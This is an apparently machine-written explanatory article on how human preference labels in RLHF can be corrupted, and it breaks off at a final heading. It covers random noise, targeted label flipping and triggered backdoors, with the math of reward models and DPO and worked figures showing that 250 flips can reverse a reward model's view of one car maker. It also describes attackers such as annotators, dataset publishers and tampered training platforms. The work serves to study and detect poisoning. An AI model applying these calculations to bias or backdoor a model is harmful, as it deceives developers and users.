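# Targeted and untargeted corruption of human feedback, and how each can be detected

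## How comparisons train a reward model, and how they can be corrupted

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. Typically a person reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. The prompt, the two answers and this label make one comparison, and developers train on tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons. Some labels are wrong, most of them presumably by accident, but somebody could also falsify labels to change how the model answers on one subject.

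Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons, 500 of which concern one car maker. A tired annotator mislabels 400 comparisons, scattered over every subject. Another annotator works carefully but has a grudge against the car maker, and reverses the labels on 400 of the comparisons about it. Each has corrupted 0.4% of the whole dataset, a share called the poisoning rate. The share of corrupted comparisons within one topic is called the local corruption rate. Among the 500 comparisons about the car maker, the tired annotator has corrupted about two, a local rate of about 0.4%, and the annotator with the grudge has corrupted 400, a local rate of 80%.

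### From comparisons to a finished model

OpenAI researchers worked out much of the standard procedure by training models to summarise Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 64,000 comparisons between summaries and used them to train a reward model. This is a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number, which scores an answer to a given prompt. They then used reinforcement learning to train the policy, the language model that writes the answers, to write ones that score highly.

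The policy never meets the human labels. It gets only the score $r(x,y)$ of its answer $y$ to prompt $x$, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the policy gives the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the starting model gives it, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy's answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on.

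*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to general instructions. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, and each ranking was split into pairwise comparisons. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 comparisons, so one person who reverses it can add 36 wrong comparisons to the data.

Developers still train on this kind of data. Anthropic lists preference data used during reinforcement learning in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and states that it may train on chats when a user sends feedback through the thumbs buttons. OpenAI's training data for GPT-5.5 includes information from users and human trainers.

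### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

Training needs a rule that connects a label to two scores. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired contests, under which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

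The function $\sigma$, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. For a comparison with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the training loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

and training adjusts the reward model to make the average of this over all comparisons as small as possible.

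Suppose the model scores A at 2 and B at 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. If the label favours A, the loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the label favours B, the loss is $-\log 0.27 \approx 1.31$, whether the annotator preferred B or the label was flipped (the preferred and rejected answers were swapped). The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has a magnitude of one minus the probability that the model gave to the label. That magnitude is 0.27 for a label favouring A and 0.73 for a label favouring B, so the gradient is almost three times as large when the label contradicts the model's prediction.

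If 100 people judge this same pair and 73 choose A while 27 choose B, the opposing pulls on the score gap cancel, since 73 × 0.27 equals 27 × 0.73, and the gap stays at 1. The gap therefore reflects how lopsided the votes were. The formula treats 27 votes from people with different taste the same as 27 mistakes or 27 lies. Flipped votes scattered across the whole dataset mostly narrow the score gaps, while flips concentrated on one topic can reverse the gaps on that topic.

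Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from the same objective. They showed that if a policy is the best possible one for some reward under the penalty above, that reward must equal $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. Write $s(y)$ for the logarithmic part, which serves as the policy's own score for an answer. The loss then has the same form as before, with $s$ in place of the reward model's score:

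$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)$$

Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. A false label affects the policy directly here, and developers have no reward model to test before training the policy.

### Overall accuracy and its ceiling

Researchers usually check a reward model by its overall accuracy, which is the share of comparisons kept out of training on which it scores the preferred answer higher. Guessing gets 50%. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, call the method "straightforward and widely adopted", and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) also treats accuracy as the field's main measure.

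Reward models are probably judged by accuracy largely because it is easy to measure. Measuring it takes some held-out comparisons and one pass of scoring. Judging a reward model by the policy it produces means training that policy, which took Stiennon and colleagues about 320 GPU-days for their 6.7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy also gives a single number for ranking models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by using four answers, only one of them right, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%. Its main score is still accuracy, averaged over domains such as factuality, mathematics and safety. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for legal questions, still uses pairwise accuracy as its primary metric.

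Even on clean data, a reward model's accuracy has known weaknesses as a measure. It depends only on which answer the model scored higher, not on the size of the gap. Wen and colleagues also found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it.

A score near 100% on ordinary human labels is unrealistic because people disagree. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites published agreement rates of 73% and 76%, and the original papers give a slightly wider range. Ouyang and colleagues report that the annotators who produced their training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group did so 77.3% of the time. In the summarisation project, annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

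Some projects found less agreement. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers and the company's researchers agreed about 63% of the time. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports 71.4% agreement among experts who compared research reports, with closer agreement on law than on the arts. People do not reliably agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and picked the same side 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but one would expect people to be more consistent when their first preference was stronger.

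Against this background, the reward models of Ouyang and colleagues look respectable, with 72.4% accuracy on the annotators whose labels they were trained on and 69.6% on other annotators. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats the human agreement rate as a practical upper bound for a model trained on such labels, but a model can exceed that rate. One that always picked the majority's favourite would match a random annotator at least as often as two annotators match each other. If agreement is 73%, this model's accuracy would be between 73% and 84%. It would be 73% if annotators are unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, and 84% if the majority is the same size on every pair.

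Reward models can score higher on benchmarks whose builders fixed the right answers in advance. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that top models passed 95% on the first RewardBench, and concludes that the benchmark is no longer useful for the best models.

Two honest annotators disagree on roughly a quarter of comparisons, so one odd label doesn't prove that someone falsified it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* that even manual screening cannot reliably identify falsified preferences, since each could be an unusual opinion.

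### Kinds of corruption

The vocabulary for deliberate errors is older than RLHF. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), which considered software that learns to tell normal network traffic from break-ins, sorted attacks along three axes. The first is influence, meaning whether the attacker tampers with the training data or only probes the finished system. The second is the kind of damage, which may mean letting something harmful through or making the system unusable. The third is specificity, which runs from "targeted" to "indiscriminate". A later version, *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), illustrated specificity with a spam filter, which an attacker can mis-train to block one particular message or legitimate mail in general.

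Both papers describe specificity as a spectrum, and for human feedback that seems right. An attacker could aim at one car, one car maker, or all advice about buying cars. Still, four kinds of corruption are worth keeping apart:

- Random label noise: every label flips with the same probability, whatever the comparison is about. Shen and colleagues simulate noise in exactly this way. Real carelessness only approximates it, because people waver more on close calls.
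- Indiscriminate corruption: somebody falsifies labels to make the model worse in general. Wu and colleagues point out that most earlier research on label flipping, which dealt with ordinary classifiers, assumed this goal.
- Targeted corruption without a trigger: somebody wants to change one behaviour, topic or answer and leave the rest alone. Wu and colleagues study attempts to promote or demote chosen outcomes, for instance a firm that wants a competitor's product to score lower. The annotator with the grudge belongs here, and the damage appears whenever a prompt touches the topic.
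- Targeted corruption with a trigger: a particular word or feature of the prompt switches the corrupted behaviour on, and without it the model behaves normally. Security researchers call this a backdoor or Trojan. It asks more of the attacker, who has to get the trigger into a prompt once the model is in use.

A developer who asks the model enough questions about the car maker has a fair chance of noticing its bias against the company, but can miss a backdoor if none of the questions contains the trigger.

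These definitions depend partly on motive, but a filter can use only the pattern of the labels, which doesn't reveal motive. A saboteur who flips labels at random produces the same dataset as careless annotators, and an honest annotator who strongly dislikes one company may produce the same dataset as a bribed one.

### Who could do it

What an attacker can achieve also depends on whether they can add comparisons or only flip existing labels. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) treats flipping as the more constrained case. An attacker who only flips labels is limited to the prompts and answers already in the dataset, so if ten comparisons mention the car maker, they can corrupt at most ten comparisons about it. An attacker who adds comparisons has no such limit and may be able to write the prompt and both answers. Wu and colleagues assume an attacker who can only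 flip labels, as does *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025), which covers both reward models and DPO.

Annotators are the most obvious people who could flip labels. Wu and colleagues consider attackers who sign up on a crowdwork site, get hired through an outsourcing firm, or pay existing annotators, and they note that the attacker's budget limits how many labels they can flip. Some developers have monitored annotators more closely than others. Stiennon and colleagues monitored agreement throughout their project. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic did not filter crowdworkers by agreement and assessed them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. Those crowdworkers also wrote their side of the conversation, so they had some control over the prompts as well as the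 labels.

An ordinary chatbot user adds new data by rating the model's answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who chooses the prompt and the upvote or downvote, but the model always writes the answer. The user can therefore reinforce only what the model can already write. In the paper's experiments, this restriction protected the model less than one might hope. Developers can at least limit how much any one user contributes. Ouyang and colleagues accepted no more than 200 prompts per user account and had hired annotators do the labelling.

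The publisher of a dataset has far more freedom because they control the prompts, answers and labels, so they can both flip labels and add comparisons. Their corruption can also reach more models, because developers often train reward models on a few public datasets, as Shen and colleagues observe.

The software that trains the reward model can also corrupt the comparisons. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) describes a proof of concept in which a developer supplies clean comparisons and the training platform flips labels on the topic it was built to target. The attacker could run the platform or tamper with an open-source one. Such an attack could reach many developers, since the paper cites over 8 million downloads for TRL, a popular RLHF library. The developer's own copy of the dataset stays clean, so checking it would not reveal the flipped labels.

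## What random label errors do to a reward model

Random label noise is probably the least worrying of the four kinds of corruption. Even when nearly a third of the labels are wrong, a reward model trained on enough data should still rank most pairs of answers correctly. However, the wrong labels shrink the gaps between its scores and waste a lot of data.

### Why the ordering survives

Take two answers, A and B, and let $s$ be the probability that an annotator who makes no slips prefers A. (This $s$ is a plain number, unrelated to the DPO score $s(y)$.) Now suppose that every label flips with probability $p$. A label can favour A in two ways. Either the annotator preferred A and the label survived, which has probability $(1-p)s$, or the annotator preferred B and the label flipped, which has probability $p(1-s)$. The share of labels that favour A is therefore

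$$s' = (1-p)s + p(1-s) = p + (1-2p)s$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$s' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2p)\left(s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

When $p$ is below 0.5, $1-2p$ is positive, so $s'$ stays on the same side of 0.5 as $s$, and random flips can shrink a majority but not reverse it. At $p = 0.5$ the labels carry no information, and above 0.5 the ordering reverses.

Suppose 90% of careful annotators would prefer A, and 30% of labels flip at random. Then the expected share of labels favouring A is $s' = 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.66$. Most labels still favour A, but the Bradley-Terry score gap that fits them, $\log\frac{s'}{1-s'}$, falls from 2.20 to 0.66.

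Large gaps shrink by a bigger factor than small ones. A pair on which 60% of annotators prefer A keeps about 40% of its gap under 30% flips, while the 90% pair keeps 30%. Even if annotators are unanimous, the noisy labels split 70 to 30, which corresponds to a gap of 0.85, so no gap should end up wider than that.

This argument treats each pair separately, but a reward model gives each answer a single score, so the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Suppose A beats B by 2.20 and B beats C by 2.20, so that A beats C by 4.40. After 30% of the labels are flipped, they imply gaps of 0.66, 0.66 and 0.82, but the first two add up to 1.33. No set of scores fits all three gaps, so training settles on a compromise. In a simple case like this one, the scores still rank the answers correctly. There is no known guarantee of this for a real network trained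 on a finite dataset, so the result needs experimental support.

Narrower gaps also weaken the reward's influence on the policy, because training balances the reward against a penalty for drifting from the starting point. If every gap shrank to 40% of its size, the policy would train exactly as if the penalty strength $\beta$ were 2.5 times as large, and the developer could compensate by lowering $\beta$. But gaps shrink by a larger fraction for obvious pairs than for close ones, so lowering $\beta$ compensates only approximately.

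### The cost in data

A reward model can still learn the ordering from enough comparisons, but flipped labels increase the number it needs. Fisher information measures how much can be learned about $s$ from one label. It is $\frac{1}{s(1-s)}$ for a clean label and $\frac{(1-2p)^2}{s'(1-s')}$ for a noisy one. On a close comparison, $s$ and $s'$ are both near one half, so the denominators are almost equal and noise multiplies the information by about $(1-2p)^2$. At 30% noise that is 0.16, so a developer needs about six times as many comparisons to learn the same amount.

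| Flip rate | Labels favouring A when $s = 0.9$ | Fitted score gap | Data needed for close comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 1× |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 1.6× |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.8× |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 6.3× |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 25× |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | no amount is enough |

Lopsided comparisons lose even more. By the same formula, when $s = 0.9$, estimating $s$ takes about 16 times as many labels at 30% noise as it does with clean labels. Similarly, one clean label picks the better answer 90% of the time, and matching that takes a majority vote of 15 noisy labels. Real datasets rarely have 15 labels for one pair, so the reward model has to pool information from similar pairs.

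The factor appeared as early as 1988 in *Learning from Noisy Examples*, where Angluin and Laird studied a learner that picks, from a finite list of rules, the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. They showed that this learner can still find a nearly correct rule when labels are flipped at random, as long as the flip rate $p$ is below one half, and that the number of examples it needs grows as $1/(1-2p)^2$. In *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan derived the same factor for a noise-corrected version of DPO.

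Ordinary datasets contain label errors before experimenters add any. If every pair has a right answer and annotators differ only because each makes mistakes at the same rate $p$, two annotators agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Several projects reported 73% agreement, which implies an error rate of about 16%. The true rate is presumably lower, since some disagreement is a matter of taste. When experimenters flip 30% of the labels, the factors $1-2p$ for the two sources of error multiply, so an existing error rate of 16% rises to about 36%.

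### Reward models with 30% of labels flipped

In the best-known test of random label errors, Shen and colleagues trained four reward models, with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, on each of four public datasets: Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons (HH-RLHF), UltraFeedback, votes from the LMSYS chatbot arena, and the safety dataset SafeRLHF. They flipped labels at random and measured accuracy on held-out comparisons. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy, and 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept at least 90%. They concluded that all four datasets are "extremely noise invariant".

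Shen and colleagues' explanation matches the derivation. As the flip rate rose, the probability that the reward models gave to the preferred answer moved towards 0.5, but accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 that probability falls. The probabilities moved towards 0.5 sooner for the HH-RLHF and LMSYS models than for the others. They suspect that HH-RLHF had more label errors to begin with.

But "invariant" is too strong. Guessing already gets 50%, so reporting accuracy as a share of the peak makes the loss look small. If a model's peak is 70%, keeping 78.9% of it leaves 55.2%, about a quarter of the way from guessing to the peak. A more typical result, 93% of the peak, leaves 65%, about three quarters of the way. A peak of around 70% is realistic. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues scored 72.4%, and *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and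 colleagues, 2025) reports 71.2% on UltraFeedback for plain DPO with a newer model, Llama-3.2-3B.

The 78.9% came from Llama2-7B on HH-RLHF and may be partly due to a training problem, since the chat version of the same model kept 92.7% on the same data.

Errors in the test labels hide some of the damage too. If a share $q$ of the held-out labels is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy $a$ has a measured accuracy of $q + (1-2q)a$, which is the flip formula again. With a quarter of the test labels wrong, a true accuracy of 90% measures as 70%, and 80% measures as 65%. A model that drops from 90% to 80% therefore appears to keep 93% of its peak accuracy, even though it makes twice as many mistakes.

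The losses in accuracy are about what one would expect from the effective loss of data. Needing six times as many comparisons, as a model does when 30% of labels are flipped, is like halving the dataset 2.6 times. On SafeRLHF, Shen and colleagues found that each doubling of the data raised accuracy by an average of 2.4 to 4.7 points, depending on the model, so 30% flips should lower it by 6 to 12 points. The actual losses were 5.6% to 15.1% of the peak, which is 4 to 11 points if the peak was 70%. This rough check suggests that reward models tolerate flips largely because they had more data than they needed. HH-RLHF fits this explanation less well. Its models reached 95% of their final accuracy with only 10% to 25% of the comparisons, yet they were no more robust than the SafeRLHF models. A higher starting level of noise would explain that.

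Shen and colleagues also measured calibration error, the average difference between a model's predicted probabilities and how often the predicted outcome occurs. Flipping 30% of the labels reduced it from 0.183 to 0.086 for UltraFeedback. This is an improvement in a narrow sense, since the model trained on the original labels was overconfident and the flips lowered its probabilities. But a model that gives every answer a 50% chance would have a calibration error of zero and be useless, as Shen and colleagues more or less concede in their appendix. A developer shouldn't take a low calibration error as a sign of clean labels.

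### Newer experiments

Later experiments mostly support this, and some measured the score gaps directly. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), on the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF. With 10% of labels flipped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, and DeBERTa's accuracy stayed above 61% until 30% were flipped. The average score gap shrank much faster, and had halved once 16% of labels were flipped for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma.

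The formula predicts that the gap will at least halve by the time 25% of labels are flipped, because small gaps shrink by a factor of $1-2p$ and larger ones shrink more. DeBERTa's results fit that prediction, but Gemma's don't. Wu suggests that the larger model's capacity made it more robust. Alternatively, the larger model may not have reached the exact fit that the formula assumes, because these models were trained for only one pass over the data.

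As more labels were flipped, confidently correct predictions fell from 39% of test comparisons to almost none at a 50% flip rate, while confidently wrong ones did not become more common. The model therefore became less confident, not confident in the wrong answers, as the derivation implies. Individual rankings changed more than accuracy did. With 10% of labels flipped, the reward model ordered 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, and with 30% flipped, it ordered 20% differently. Some of these changes must have corrected earlier mistakes, or accuracy would have fallen further. Retraining on the same labels with another random seed would probably also change a few rankings.

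The correlation between a reward model's scores and answer length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped. The model apparently relies more on superficial features such as length when the labels are less informative about quality.

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports DPO results for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on HH-RLHF. Accuracy fell from 63.3% with the original labels to 62.9% with 20% of labels flipped, 58.5% with 30% and 57.0% with 40%. With 30% flipped, the policy kept 92% of its peak accuracy but only 64% of its margin over the 50% expected from random guessing.

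*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a noise test on a larger reward model, Llama-3.1-8B. Annotators had recorded the strength of each preference on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3, and the experimenters replaced some of these labels with random points on the scale. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.3% with no replacements, 80.4% with 25%, 75.7% with 50% and 53.2% with 100%. Only about three in seven random labels point the wrong way, so replacing half of the labels is more like flipping 21% of them. When 75% of the labels were random, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 87.2% on ordinary chat and from 72.8% to 54.8% on the harder chat questions. This fits the expectation that random errors should affect close comparisons first. The models used a single random seed, and accuracy in some of the other categories changed erratically.

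### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

A developer who knows how often labels flip can correct for it in the loss. Chowdhury and colleagues call their version for DPO robust DPO, or rDPO, and the same correction works for reward models. Let $z$ be the score gap between the answer labelled as preferred and the other one, and let $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$ be the ordinary loss. A flip turns $z$ into $-z$. The aim is a corrected loss $\hat\ell$ that, averaged over the possible flips, equals the ordinary loss on the true label. This has to hold whichever answer is better:

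$$(1-p)\,\hat\ell(z) + p\,\hat\ell(-z) = \ell(z)$$
$$(1-p)\,\hat\ell(-z) + p\,\hat\ell(z) = \ell(-z)$$

Multiplying the top equation by $1-p$ and the bottom one by $p$, then subtracting, removes $\hat\ell(-z)$. Since $(1-p)^2 - p^2 = 1-2p$, the result is

$$\hat\ell(z) = \frac{(1-p)\,\ell(z) - p\,\ell(-z)}{1-2p}$$

For the sigmoid, $\ell(z) - \ell(-z) = -z$, so the corrected loss simplifies to

$$\hat\ell(z) = \ell(z) - \frac{p}{1-2p}\,z$$

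Every label gives the gap an extra push of constant size, which is 0.75 at 30% noise. In the earlier example, 66% of the labels favour A and 34% favour B. At a gap of 2.20 the model gives A a probability of 0.9, so each label for A pushes with a strength of 0.1 + 0.75 = 0.85, and each label for B pushes the other way with a strength of 0.9 + 0.75 = 1.65. The two totals balance, because 0.66 × 0.85 and 0.34 × 1.65 are both 0.561, so the gap settles at 2.20, the same value it would reach with clean labels.

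The correction restores the size of the gap but can't recover the lost information. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) shows this in a simulation using a linear model with known true parameters. It splits the model's error into direction, which determines how the model ranks answers, and scale, which determines the size of the gaps. With random flips, rDPO cut the total error from 0.632 to 0.406. The angle between the estimated and true directions was 0.383 with or without the correction, so all of the improvement was in the scale. With clean labels, the angle was 0.150.

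As a side effect, the corrected loss for a single label falls without limit as $z$ grows. Opposing labels on similar pairs normally keep the gap bounded, but most comparisons have only one label, and a model flexible enough to fit each comparison separately can keep widening the gap.

The derivation assumes that the flip rate is known and is the same for every comparison. In practice the rate is unknown, so Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. A bad guess can make the model less accurate. If a developer assumes a rate $q$, the corrected loss moves the model's probability towards $(s'-q)/(1-2q)$. With clean labels, $s' = 0.9$ and $q = 0.3$, this target is 1.5. No probability can reach that, so the reward gap keeps growing until something else stops it. In the simulation by Luo and colleagues,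 rDPO's error with no flips was 0.445, compared with 0.162 for plain DPO.

The assumption of a uniform rate is a little less restrictive than it sounds. Suppose tired annotators tend to pick whichever answer appears first, so that labels flip 10% of the time when the better answer comes first and 30% of the time when it comes second. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that such noise is equivalent in expected loss to symmetric noise at the average rate, which is 20% if the better answer comes first half the time. The assumption fails when flips depend on what the answers contain, a case that *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models. It also fails when somebody concentrates the flips on one topic, where a single average rate would be badly wrong.

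### How well the corrections work

Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO on an easy task. They trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using only pairs in which one review was clearly more positive, and flipped 40% of the labels. On a scale that runs up to 1, the finished policy's average reward was 0.99 with rDPO, the same as training on clean labels gave, and 0.88 with plain DPO.

The correction helped less on general instructions. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on about 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons and had a separate reward model judge its answers against those of a policy trained by DPO on unflipped labels, so a 50% win rate means the two policies are equally good. At 10%, 20% and 30% flips, plain DPO won 45.9%, 41.7% and 34.5% of the time, while rDPO, given the true flip rate, won 49.4%, 46.6% and 40.0%. In most of the experiments above, accuracy barely moves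 at 10% or 20% flips, but here the finished policy was clearly worse.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) reports a steeper decline for rDPO, from 49.4% with 5% of labels flipped to 26.9% with 30% flipped. The test used the same base model but only the 80-prompt Vicuna set and a single training run, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

Both teams' methods try to judge each label separately. PLC-DPO compares the label with the policy's current score gap. If the two strongly disagree, it treats the label as probably flipped and trains partly in the opposite direction. If the gap is small, it treats the pair as closer to a tie. Luo and colleagues instead give each comparison a reliability weight, which they lower only when the policy clearly contradicts the label. In their tests, both methods won about 54% of the time at every flip rate, so policies trained on flipped labels beat one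 trained by DPO on unflipped labels.

These methods mostly don't find the flipped labels. Luo and colleagues knew which labels they had flipped, so they could check whether each correction fell on one of them. At the three flip rates, 10%, 20% and 30% of PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped comparisons, exactly what chance would give. Their own method did better, but it flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones. Both methods also beat plain DPO when no labels were flipped, with win rates of 53.8% and 52.8%, so much of the benefit probably comes from not fitting any label too closely.

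Luo and colleagues also derive a limit on how accurate any such method can be. Suppose someone knows the true score gap $d$ between two answers and sees one label, which was equally likely to have been flipped or left alone. Even the best rule for deciding whether it was flipped would be wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, which is 27% for a gap of 1.

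## How targeted corruption concentrates its effect

Random flips can't reverse a majority until they affect half of all the labels. Someone who targets a single topic only has to corrupt half the labels in that topic, which may be a fraction of a percent of the dataset if the topic is small.

Let the topic hold a share $q$ of all comparisons. Suppose that corrupted comparisons make up a share $e$ of the dataset and all fall inside the topic, so that the local corruption rate is $e/q$. If the saboteur flips labels there without regard to which answer they favour, the formula for random flips still holds within the topic, with $e/q$ as the flip rate:

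$$s' - \tfrac{1}{2} = \left(1-\frac{2e}{q}\right)\left(s-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

When $e$ exceeds $q/2$, the right-hand side changes sign and the learned ordering on the topic reverses, while the labels on every other topic stay the same. Scattered flips would have to cover more than half of the whole dataset to reverse that ordering, so concentrating the flips on one topic reduces the number needed by a factor of $1/q$.

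### 250 flips among 100,000 comparisons

Suppose 400 of 100,000 comparisons concern the car maker, so $q$ is 0.4%, and each pairs a fair answer with one hostile to the company. Honest annotators choose the fair answer 90% of the time, which gives 360 labels for fair answers and 40 for hostile ones. The annotator with the grudge flips 250 of the 400 labels. This makes the poisoning rate 0.25% over the whole dataset, but the local rate among comparisons about the car maker is 62.5%.

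If the annotator ignores which answer each label favours, about 225 of the flips change labels for fair answers and 25 change labels for hostile ones. That leaves 360 − 225 + 25 = 160 labels for fair answers, or 40%. The fitted score gap falls from 2.20 to −0.41, so the reward model now scores the hostile answer higher.

| Corruption | Local rate | Labels favouring the fair answer | Fitted score gap |
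|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 360 of 400 | 2.20 |
| 250 flips scattered over the dataset | about 0.25% | about 359 of 400 | 2.18 |
| 250 flips within the topic, whatever the label | 62.5% | 160 of 400 | −0.41 |
| 250 flips within the topic, only of labels for fair answers | 62.5% | 110 of 400 | −0.97 |

If the same 250 flips were spread at random, about one would fall in the topic, and the chance of more than four falling there would be less than 0.5%. Reversing the topic with random flips would take more than 50,000 of them.

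A real saboteur would presumably flip only the labels they dislike, as in the last row, which lowers the local rate needed for a tie to $s - \tfrac{1}{2}$. Here that is 40%, or 160 flips. If honest annotators had chosen the fair answer only 75% of the time, 100 flips would produce a tie, at a local rate of 25% and a poisoning rate of 0.1%. Topics on which honest people disagree are therefore easier to reverse. The threshold is one half when honest labels are unanimous or when the saboteur flips labels without looking at them.

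An attacker who can only add comparisons needs twice as many as one who can flip existing labels, because each flip removes an honest vote and adds a false one. If the labels are split 360 to 40, reaching a tie takes 320 added comparisons or 160 flips.

### Why a trigger needs less data

Now suppose the corruption targets every prompt containing a particular made-up word. No honest annotator has labelled such a prompt, so there is no majority to outvote, and the local corruption rate is 100% from the first corrupted comparison. Adding more honest comparisons without the word hardly helps, because they contribute nothing to the gradient of a weight that responds only to the word, which leaves the corrupted labels as the only evidence about that weight.

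*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes target damage, the harm on inputs the attacker cares about, from collateral damage, the harm on all other inputs. A backdoor targets ordinary data with a trigger added, so any harm on ordinary data without the trigger is collateral damage.

Targeted corruption requires fewer corrupted examples than untargeted corruption, but a few may still not be enough. A triggered prompt keeps all its ordinary features, which favour the fair answer, so the model has to learn a response to the trigger that is strong enough to override them. Jagielski and colleagues, writing about classifiers, describe backdoor attacks as needing a fairly large share of the training data, such as 10% or 20%. The local-rate argument doesn't explain why an attacker would need that much, but it can't be used to calculate the right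 share either, because that depends on how quickly a given model learns the trigger.

### What the simple model leaves out

The calculation treats the topic as independent of the rest of the data. A real reward model scores an answer about one car maker partly based on what it has learned from answers about other companies, which can weaken the attack or spread it.

In the extreme case, a model cannot tell the car maker from a rival that also has 400 comparisons, again split 360 to 40, so it learns one ordering from all 800 labels. After the 250 undirected flips, 160 + 360 = 520 labels, or 65%, favour the fair answer, so the model still ranks that answer higher for both companies. But the score gap falls from 2.20 to 0.62 for both, even though none of the rival's labels were flipped. A real model will be somewhere between this case and complete separation of the two companies. Larger models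 presumably separate topics better, which would make targeted corruption both easier and narrower.

Jagielski and colleagues proved that some attacks of this kind are impossible to defend against in models that do separate topics. Their result covers models that decide locally, such as a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each case by a vote among the most similar training examples. They also found narrow effects in neural networks, which have no such built-in separation. Adding 126 corrupted examples to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, produced a 74% error rate on one group of similar images, while accuracy on the other images stayed close to that of a model trained on clean data. On a dataset of faces, 29 examples raised the error on one group by 50%. These numbers come from image classifiers and don't carry over to reward models, but they show that the damage to a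 neural network can be confined to a small group of inputs.

Topics of the same size also differ in how easily they can be reversed. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) compares the loss of a clean model with that of a model that gets the targeted group wrong, and finds that the difference correlates strongly with how well attacks work. If a model can get one group wrong and still fit the rest of the data nearly as well, the honest data does little to counter the attack. A topic is therefore probably easier to reverse if it resembles nothing else in the dataset than if it shares most of its features with many honest comparisons.

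### The classical limit on malicious errors

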